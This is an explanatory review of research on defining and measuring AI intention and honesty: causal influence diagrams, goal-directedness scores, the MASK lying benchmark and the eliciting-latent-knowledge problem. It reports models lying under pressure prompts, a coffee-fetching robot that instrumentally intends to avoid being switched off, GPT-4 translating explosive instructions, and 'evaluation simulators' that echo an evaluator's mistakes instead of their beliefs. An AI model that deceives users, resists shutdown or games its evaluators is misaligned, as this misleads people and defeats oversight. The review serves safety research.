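Suppose a man gives his uncle a harmless pill, believing it is poison. He intends to kill his uncle, although the pill can't do it. A nurse who gives a patient a poisonous pill, believing it is medicine, doesn't intend to kill anyone. In both cases, the person's intention depends on what they believe about the pill, even though that belief is false.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a harder case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his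 uncle.

Someone can be to blame for an outcome without having intended it. If a doctor prescribes a fatal drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge his blame by the probability of harm he would have assigned after reading them.

Under Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent that suits algorithms, an agent must foresee an outcome to intend it, but the outcome need not be likely and the attempt need not succeed. Otherwise, someone who fired at a distant victim could say he never intended to hit anyone because he would probably miss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less comfortable with unlikely outcomes, and find it more natural to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win than that they intend to.

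### Causal influence diagrams

Formal definitions of intention use causal influence diagrams, which are maps of a decision with arrows from causes to effects. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe three kinds of nodes:

- A decision node, usually drawn as a square, is a choice that the agent makes.
- A chance node, a circle, is anything else that can vary, such as whether the patient is ill.
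- A utility node, a diamond, is a number for how much the agent values something. The agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers.

An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The diagram comes with probabilities for every node except the decision. The agent supplies the missing probabilities by adopting a policy, a rule for what to do given what it knows. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends these diagrams to several agents at once and shows that the resulting "causal games" cover earlier formal models of blame and intention.

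In the scan example, the square is the choice of whether to scan. Arrows run from it to three circles: whether anyone finds the disease, whether the hospital earns a fee, and whether the patient suffers discomfort. Another arrow runs from the patient's illness to the finding. If the assistant cares about one of the three effects, an arrow runs from that effect to a diamond.

A diagram can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. A diagram of what the man with the pill believes has an arrow from the pill to his uncle's death, but an accurate diagram does not. Definitions of intention normally use the diagram of the agent's beliefs.

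### Guaranteeing an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea is that an agent acts for the sake of an outcome if it would no longer need the action were that outcome guaranteed. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, restate their definition for influence diagrams. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative policy, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends to influence a variable O if some set Y that includes O satisfies

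EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π)

and the condition fails if anything is removed from Y. In words, the alternative becomes at least as good as the agent's actual policy once the variables in Y are sure to turn out as they would have anyway.

Suppose three assistants each believe that a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, and that a scan would find it if it is there. Each counts the discomfort as a cost of 1. The first assistant values finding the disease at 10 and doesn't care about the fee. The second values the fee at 3 and doesn't care about the disease. The third values both, at 10 and 3. For the first assistant, the scan is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The table compares this with not scanning when something else guarantees some of the effects:

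| Option | Values the finding | Values the fee | Values both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| No scan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No scan, finding guaranteed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No scan, fee guaranteed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No scan, discomfort guaranteed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| No scan, finding and fee guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 6 |

(Guaranteeing the finding means that an ill patient's disease will come to light without the scan, for instance because another hospital is already looking for it.)

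The first assistant would stop ordering the scan if the finding were guaranteed, because 3 is more than 2. It would still order the scan if the fee or the discomfort were guaranteed. It therefore intends only the finding. The second assistant intends only the fee. Both have the same beliefs and order the same scan, so observing the scan alone doesn't show which outcome each one intends. This is the identification problem. Asking them why they ordered it would help only if they answered honestly.

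All of the assistants foresee the discomfort, but none of them intends it, because guaranteeing it would give them no reason to skip the scan. The discomfort is a side effect rather than an aim. The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent. Some legal concepts of intent also include side effects that are almost certain. Under such a concept, someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even though he doesn't aim at them.

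The requirement that nothing can be removed from Y excludes side effects. For the first assistant, guaranteeing both the finding and the discomfort makes not scanning worth 3 − 1 = 2, which equals the value of the scan. But guaranteeing the finding alone is enough, so the discomfort doesn't count as intended.

### From variables to particular outcomes

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon has influenced that outcome but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step. An agent intends to bring about a particular value of O if it intends to influence O, considers that value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better.

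Ward and colleagues show that this step goes wrong when the best outcome is beyond the agent's control. Their example is a recommender system that earns utility when a user watches its videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the most utility, but the system's recommendations don't cause this. Under the two-step definition, the system intends the user to fall asleep but doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce.

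Their own definition attaches intention to outcomes in particular settings. A setting specifies everything in the diagram that is left to chance. The new condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π, but only in the settings W)

Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary. The recommender intends the user to watch in settings where its choice of video makes the difference, but not in settings where the user falls asleep. The assistant intends to find the disease in settings where the patient is ill and only the scan would reveal it. If the patient is healthy, there is no disease to find with or without the scan, so W excludes those settings. But the assistant can't tell these settings apart when it orders the scan, so it scans a healthy patient because the scan might have revealed the disease.

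Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to a utility node. If an assistant doesn't care about money, its diagram has no arrow from the fee to a utility node, so it can't intend the fee. A path does not guarantee intention, however. One runs from the scan through the discomfort to the assistant's utility, but the assistant doesn't intend the discomfort, because it counts against the scan.

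### Inferring intention from behavior

An observer rarely knows an agent's diagram or its utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioral definition that requires neither. They treat a system as a function Γ that gives a policy for each version of the environment M. If π is the system's policy in M, it behaviorally intends an outcome when some set Y that includes the outcome, with nothing unnecessary in Y or W, satisfies

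Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π in the settings W)

In words, the system changes its policy when something else guarantees the outcome.

This definition provably agrees with the subjective one if the system meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, which means it maximizes expected utility under every possible change to the environment. It must also switch to the alternative policy unless its original policy is strictly better.

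The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing an outcome the original policy would have produced anyway doesn't change that policy's value. If an optimal system switches to the alternative once the outcome is guaranteed, the alternative must then be at least as good, which is the condition for subjective intention. Conversely, if the system subjectively intends the outcome, the alternative is at least as good once the outcome is guaranteed. An optimal system must switch if the alternative is better, but if the two are equal, only the second condition ensures that it switches.

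If the scan caused no discomfort, the first assistant would be indifferent between scanning and not scanning once the finding was guaranteed. It might order the scan anyway, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had never intended to find the disease. A test of intention therefore works better when the action has some drawback.

The behavioral definition also uses the real environment instead of the agent's beliefs. This makes little difference for a robustly optimal system, which must have learned a roughly correct causal model, as a separate theorem shows. But the man with the harmless pill has an uncle who survives, so the uncle's death can't count as intended under this definition.

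More seriously, the definition attributes intention to almost anything that adapts. A thermostat switches the heating off when sunshine has already warmed the room, so under this definition it would intend to warm the room. Likewise, a short program that orders a scan whenever the diagnosis field in a record is blank would intend to obtain a diagnosis. The theorem doesn't cover these systems, because they are far from optimal across all changes to their environment. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is more appropriate for systems that can be better modeled as rational agents.

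One way to test whether a system intends an outcome or only reacts to a particular cue is to guarantee the outcome in several ways and check whether the system stops each time. The scan software stops when someone enters the diagnosis in the field, but not when the diagnosis arrives in an attached letter. An assistant that intends to find the disease should stop in both cases. The more varied the guarantees that stop the action, the less likely the system is to be reacting only to a particular cue.

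### Tests on game-playing agents and language models

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioral definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. It had not intended to get the coin, or at least the coin alone had not been a sufficient reason. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route to collect the coin, so it did count as intending to get it.

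Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, which is far behind the leading models of 2026. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

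In another test, GPT-4's task was to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple case is a control, showing that GPT-4 did not stop just because the user mentioned a fruit.

A third example shows how such tests can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, so under the behavioral definition it had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs. Alternatively, naming the explosive may have changed its preferences by making it give more weight to avoiding harm.

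This problem affects any test that guarantees an outcome by adding a sentence to a prompt. If researchers tell the medical assistant that the patient is already in discomfort, it might cancel the scan out of concern for the patient. The test would then count the discomfort as an outcome the assistant intended. Control sentences that guarantee nothing help detect such effects. In their maze experiments, for example, Okcu and colleagues included a neutral sentence that named no move.

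A model can recommend the same scan in different words, so it can also be unclear whether its policy has changed. Ward and colleagues looked for a difference in meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that comparing individual tokens is often inadequate for this reason, and compare high-level features of actions instead. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses another language model to judge whether a model's text agrees with a chosen sub-goal after an intervention.

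*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) starts from a recorded run of an autonomous system. It calculates an "intention quotient" for the run and a score for the agent's agency. If these are inconclusive, it generates and analyzes similar scenarios until there is enough evidence or the number of scenarios reaches a limit.

An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes close to testing for an intended means, although they did not design it to. In a maze with a key and a locked door, gpt-oss-20b picked up the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, so that the path was open without the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. It had therefore mostly collected the key to get through the door.

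Even without the door, 75% of the model's inefficient moves were toward the key. In a grid with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The behavioral definition can't distinguish wanting the key for its own sake from a habit of moving toward keys.

### Several motives and intended means

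The assistant that values both the finding and the fee would order the scan for either one alone, so guaranteeing only one of them doesn't stop it. An experimenter who guaranteed one effect at a time would wrongly conclude that it intended neither. The definitions avoid this mistake by letting Y contain several variables. When both effects are guaranteed, not scanning is worth 6 and scanning is worth 5, so the assistant wouldn't scan, which means it intends both effects. With many possible motives, however, an experimenter would have to test a very large number of combinations.

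Motives are harder to separate when one leads to the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a student for whom studying has a utility of -1. Studying will get her good grades, worth 10 to her, and the grades will get her a job, also worth 10. Either would be reason enough to study. But guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone satisfy the condition and Y doesn't include the job. The definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. But if the diagram has a separate node for the sense of accomplishment that makes good grades valuable to her, she has to be guaranteed both the accomplishment and the job before she will stop studying, so she intends both.

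The choice of nodes also affects whether a harmful means counts as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit a man and stop. If the diagram has separate nodes for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision is needed to stop the trolley. If one node stands for both, that person also intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second diagram appropriate for someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision.

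This makes intention relative to how an agent divides up the world, which is reasonable if intention depends on the agent's beliefs. But an observer then needs to know which distinctions a language model draws, and probing for one fact at a time doesn't reveal them.

Means are important for AI safety because many different goals can require the same means. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the machine and stop anyone from switching it off on the way. If its users guaranteed that nobody would switch it off, the robot could fetch the coffee without resisting. It therefore intends to stay switched on, even though its only goal is to fetch coffee.

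### Alternatives the agent never considered

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on the alternatives to its action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with a reference set of alternatives, which might include doing nothing, doing what people expect the agent to do, or doing what society regards as moral.

Suppose the assistant that cares about both effects values the fee at only 1.5, so that the scan is worth 3.5. A painless blood test would find the disease equally well but earn no fee, so it is worth 3. The assistant orders the scan for both the finding and the fee compared with doing nothing, but only for the fee compared with the blood test, because the blood test would also find the disease.

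If the assistant didn't know the blood test was an option, it seems unfair to say that it chose the scan over the blood test for the money. A definition based on the agent's own beliefs should leave out alternatives that the agent didn't know it had. But the agent can know about an alternative without thinking about it at the time. An experienced doctor might order a scan by routine, without considering anything else, but would skip it if the disease had already been found. She still intends to find the disease, because the definitions depend on what she would do if circumstances were different, not on what she was thinking when she ordered the scan.

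An agent with no alternative can't intend its action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require at least two possible actions, so movements during an epileptic seizure don't count as intended. Someone acting at gunpoint has an alternative only if the diagram includes the option of refusing and being shot.

### Noisy and mistaken choices

Language models choose with some randomness, so an assistant that orders the right test 95% of the time will sometimes order the wrong one by accident. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent takes the one with lower expected utility under its own beliefs. The alternative is already better before any outcome is guaranteed, so Y is empty and, under the definitions, the agent doesn't intend any outcome of its action.

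Under both definitions, then, an agent facing two options intends an outcome only when its choice fits its beliefs and preferences, so that its belief–action gap is zero. This is sensible for slips but less so for weakness of will. A smoker may judge that a cigarette isn't worth the harm and light one anyway. Most people would say that he intends to smoke it, but neither definition assigns his action an intended outcome unless his utilities include the craving.

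The behavioral definition has the opposite problem with noise, because any change in a system's policy satisfies it. The system would count as intending the finding even if guaranteeing it only reduced the share of patients scanned from 80% to 79%. A reduction from 80% to 10% would be much better evidence that the finding was the aim, but the definition doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers need repeated trials to measure the difference.

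### Measuring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues define it as how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and it is close to interpretationism.

Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares the system's choices with those of an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence, β. For a single decision, this agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU). The score is

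MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(chosen action) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible actions. The last term is the log probability of a random guess, so the score shows how much the supposed goal improves on guessing.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and sees which side the cheese is on. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best β also gives this choice an 80% chance, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. This score handles noisy choices better than a yes-or-no definition.

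A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. An easy goal also produces a lower score, since many policies achieve it by chance. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 for a goal area of one square to 16.8 for three squares. (These scores are larger because they add up many decisions.)

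A high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system intends it. Suppose an assistant scans every patient. Scanning everyone is the best way to find disease, earn fees and cause discomfort, so each of these goals predicts the assistant's behavior perfectly, and it scores 0.69 on all three. The measure can't distinguish an aim from a side effect when the two always occur together. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Guaranteeing each effect is an intervention that does this.

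The measure also cannot always separate a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect its final goal only through some intermediate outcome, the system will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the final goal. If o3 could avoid further changes to itself only by getting a grader's approval, its choices would look at least as directed at approval as at avoiding changes.

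The score also depends on which outcomes researchers think to measure. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes is uninformative. If a system pursues an outcome that nobody has measured, its score will be misleadingly low.

All of these comparisons assume that the system's beliefs are right. A system that misjudges where the cheese is will seem not to want it. Arghal and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing gpt-oss-20b's moves with the best moves on a map decoded from its activations. In grids without keys or doors, a nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70% of cells. It usually found the approximate positions of the model and the goal but often missed walls.

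On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate representations rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behavior better than the map meant to represent its beliefs. Some mistakes would also match the decoded map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one is often optimal. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the match, but it also makes more moves count as optimal whatever the model believes.

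Editing the activations gave no support for the map either. Editing a single layer at the tokens from which the probe had read the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once, at either the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the move.

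## Honesty and accuracy measured separately

Statements are the easiest choices to compare with beliefs, because honesty only requires the two to match, regardless of the model's values. If a question has a known answer, researchers can also compare the belief with that answer to score accuracy separately.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether language models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

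1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, and the researchers record its response.
2. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the same proposition neutrally, after telling it only that it is a helpful assistant.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads every response and works out which answer it gives, if any.
4. A program compares the answers. Statement against belief gives honesty, and belief against fact gives accuracy.

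One neutral question on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. Suppose the pressure prompt makes the model a publicist for the zoo. If the model tells a visitor that there are mammoths but answers "no" to the neutral question, its belief is accurate and its statement is a lie. A model that believed the zoo had mammoths and said so would be honest but inaccurate. If it believed this but told the visitor there were none, it would be lying even though its statement was true, and a test that compared only statements with facts would mark the lie as correct.

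The pressure prompts come in six kinds. Some give the model private facts and a reason to misrepresent them. Others ask it to invent statistics, write disinformation, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by a false statement it has already made. The researchers left out prompts containing supposed new evidence, because those might change the model's belief as well as its statement.

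A single neutral answer could be a guess. The researchers therefore ask the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition, and nothing it states about that proposition can count as a lie. They don't count evasive responses as lies either. The honesty score is

honesty = 1 − P(lie)

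where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model lies. The score therefore gives the same credit for an honest answer, an evasion and a missing belief.

In some examples, the prompt supplies the facts, and the researchers assume that the model believes them. Such examples make up 27% of the benchmark's 500 private examples. The automated judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' final verdicts 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they labeled by hand, so small differences between models are not reliable.

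### Scale and the two scores

Seven of the ten leading models in the original results lied in more than 40% of the examples, and none was honest in as many as half. These figures do not estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts to make models lie and tried them out on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows five of the models tested. Its last column is the number of honest answers divided by the number of honest answers and lies:

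| Model | Lies | Honest | Evades or has no belief | Honesty score | Accuracy | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 50.8% | 66.0% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 20.8% | 51% |

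Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

It is harder to tell whether larger models are *less* honest. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a tiny model that gets about a fifth of the propositions right, has a higher honesty score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because it has no stable belief or gives no clear answer. To account for this, Ren and colleagues excluded examples in which a model had no belief. The correlation was still negative but weaker. They also tried a stricter score, in which they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. With the same exclusion, they found no correlation on that score.

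In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed also excluding evasions, as the table's last column does. By that measure, the honest share falls from 51% in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 32% in the largest. But a model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would match its own stated belief half the time, so 51% is not good evidence that the small model is honest.

The accuracy scores have a weakness too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the reference answers, and a person searched for the answer only when the two models disagreed. The lead researchers then reviewed nearly every example by hand, but they could have missed an error that both models made.

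To find out why some models lie more than others, Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices. The outcomes included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest outcomes more tended to lie less, with a correlation of about −0.52 with all examples included. Some lies may therefore fit the models' preferences.

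### Results since the original study

Some later models score much higher. In September 2025, the best score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, was 96.13%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.33%. The best score in the newer version from Scale Labs is 96.28%. Both versions also include capable models with low scores, such as an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.93%) and Llama 4 Maverick (49.73%).

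The two relations come apart most clearly in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports both scores for each model:

| Model | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.6% | 68.8% |
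| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 84.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are almost equally accurate, but their honesty scores differ by 45 points. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more accurate and slightly less honest, though a result from one model is weak evidence of a general effect.

The definition behind these honesty scores is not quite clear. Shanghai AI Lab gives a formula that leaves out evasions and missing beliefs. That formula gives 38% when applied to the original counts for Llama 3.1 70B. The lab reports 56.2%, almost the same as the model's original score of 56.5%, so it may have kept the original definition.

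Results published in 2026 show a similar spread. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, Meta's programming model. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public examples on 12 models that process both images and text, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored high. The same models played a game in which one player is a secret impostor. Their honesty scores had no statistically significant relation to how often they won as the impostor. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relation, and deception is part of the game, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that is honest elsewhere to lose. All the models named in these two studies came out in 2025, so their scores may not apply to the leading models of October 2026.

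Developers have also started to use the benchmark to decide whether a model is fit for release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses it to measure how often the model lies, and reports that training for honesty lowered the rate. According to a critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company set a 50% limit on dishonesty and then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that people would use this model for programming, not as a general assistant. xAI has since become SpaceXAI, whose *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* report scores on a version called MASK-Rectified. These scores may not be comparable with the others.

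### Whether the neutral answer is the belief

All of these scores treat the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. A neutral prompt removes one reason to misreport, but others may remain. For example, training could have rewarded the model for giving a certain answer to plain questions. The helpful assistant is also a role, just as a zoo's publicist is. If beliefs belong partly to the role, a model that answers differently in the two roles might be expressing two characters' beliefs rather than lying.

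Ren and colleagues have two replies. First, they count an answer as a belief only if it is consistent with answers to related questions, and larger models pass these checks more often. Second, they ran a follow-up experiment with GPT-4o. After each response to a pressure prompt, they sent a message designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and asked whether it had told the truth. For responses classed as honest or as lies, the model's answers agreed with the benchmark's classifications 83.6% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because GPT-4o stayed in its role.

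The follow-up question makes it less likely that most of the lies are sincere statements by a character, because the model disowned them within the same conversation. But the question is neutral, so it would not detect a model that consistently misreports a belief whenever it is asked neutrally.

This is a minor worry for questions about mammoths and poverty rates, because the answers are easy to look up and models have little incentive to hide them. It is a bigger worry when a model has information that the people asking cannot check.

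A second gap is that the test infers the model's intention from the scenario instead of measuring it. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true, but their test measures only the contradiction. A model that writes a false press release might intend only to complete the task. Researchers could check this by telling the model that the readers already believe the falsehood and seeing whether it still writes the release.

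### Truthfulness and honesty in causal models

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what training can achieve when developers cannot check the answers. Eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named in 2021, is the problem of training a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about facts that the people asking cannot observe (latent variables).

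In the paper's main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements, so they can check an answer about rainfall, but nobody has measured sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the reporter may be able to infer it, but the developers cannot base its reward directly on whether the sun shone.

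Friedl and colleagues describe this situation with two causal influence diagrams, the maps of a decision used to define intention. One represents the real environment and the other the environment as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. An answer y about a variable Y is honest if it is the agent's best guess:

P(Y = y given the observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ given the observations), for every other value y′

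Honesty depends on the probabilities in the agent's own diagram. Suppose sunshine is 80% likely given the measurements, but the agent's diagram puts it at 40%, and the day turns out sunny. Answering "sunny" would then be truthful but dishonest, while answering "not sunny" would be honest but untruthful.

The researchers limited this definition to flat assertions because chatbots mostly answer that way. It can therefore miss a misreport that matters for a decision. A medical model that answers "not ill" counts as honest whether it estimates the patient's risk at 0.05 or 0.30. If the threshold for ordering a test is 0.10, a doctor needs to know which estimate the model made.

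An honest agent can be wrong for two reasons. The paper illustrates them with a football referee who has to decide whether a player is offside. In one case, the referee trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time, and this time they are wrong. He reports his best guess, and nobody in his position could have done better. In the other case, the assistants are always right, but the referee believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He had all the information he needed, but his model of the situation was false.

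### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that is "in a position to correctly guess", meaning that its observations leave only one possible answer in the real environment. They prove that above some level of capability, such an agent's best guess is always right, so its honest answers are the same as its truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Let δ be the largest amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible policy's under any change to its environment. If δ is small, the probabilities in the agent's diagram must be within Kδ of the real ones, where K is a constant that depends on the environment. Since the real probability of the right answer is 1, the agent's probability for it is at least 1 − Kδ. When Kδ is below one half, the right answer is the agent's best guess. For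 example, if K is 10 and δ is 0.02, the agent gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.8.

The first condition is demanding. If days with certain measurements are sunny 90% of the time, the measurements don't fully determine the weather, and even a perfect forecaster will honestly give the wrong answer on a tenth of those days. The theorem also applies only if the best decision depends on the state of the environment and the agent's decision affects nothing except its own reward. This last requirement excludes a medical agent whose decisions change the patient's health, but not a weather reporter, whose reports don't affect the weather.

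Within these limits, developers who want honesty could reward true answers. This would work even for an agent that is sometimes wrong, because giving its best guess gives it the best chance of a reward. The Brier score similarly rewards forecasters for reporting their sincere probabilities, but a scoring rule only has to work while forecasters are being rewarded. Developers want an agent to stay honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers and nobody can check some of them.

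### An agent that predicts its evaluator

In practice, developers reward answers that an evaluator, either a person or an automated process, judges to be true. That judgment is only a best guess, so an agent could earn the reward by reporting what it believes or by predicting the evaluator's judgment. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the judgment an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the evaluator sees only the temperature and assumes that warm days are sunny and cold ones overcast. During training, this is always correct. After training, the agent also meets cold, bright days, which it can recognize from the other measurements:

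| Day | Actual weather | Evaluator's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, in training | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cold, in training | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast |
| Cold and bright, after training | Sunny | Overcast | Sunny | Overcast |

The two agents give identical answers in training and both earn every reward, so no record of those answers could show the developers which one they have. On the cold, bright day, the simulator knows the sun is shining but says it isn't.

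Friedl and colleagues prove this in general. They consider an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The objectives of being right and agreeing with the evaluator then have the same best policies in training but different ones outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce a simulator, even though the evaluator made no mistakes there. This is a case of goal misgeneralization.

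The paper's practical example is a program that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels written by an engineer. Even if every label is right, the program may learn either to find faults or to predict the engineer's opinion. The difference appears only with code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that training may produce a simulator, but not that it will or how likely that is. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which the paper defines to mean that, for all the developers know, the training might output either agent. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others. They might favor honesty, for instance if reporting a belief is simpler than also modeling the evaluator, but the paper offers no evidence about that. It shows only that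 correct feedback alone cannot determine which agent training produces.

A simulator would also do well on MASK's neutral questions. They concern checkable facts, which the evaluator nearly always gets right, so the simulator's answers would be correct and consistent. If the evaluator did have a false belief, the simulator would repeat it every time, and the benchmark would classify the simulator as honest but holding an inaccurate belief.

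### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

The result is stronger if the evaluator already makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn when to expect them. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in all the training conditions.

Suppose 10% of training days are cold and bright, and the evaluator always calls such days overcast. An honest agent earns the reward on 90% of days and a simulator on 100%. The honest agent is not robustly capable by this definition because its policy is not the best one. The simulator's answers on cold, bright days are dishonest, since an agent this capable knows that the sun is shining.

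Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the evaluator misjudges a random tenth of days, no agent can predict which ones, and telling the truth still earns the most reward. This holds even when an agent can recognize the kind of day the evaluator often misjudges, as long as the evaluator is usually right on those days. If it misjudges a random 30% of cold, bright days, "sunny" is still the best prediction of its verdict. Dishonesty earns more than honesty only where the evaluator is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one.

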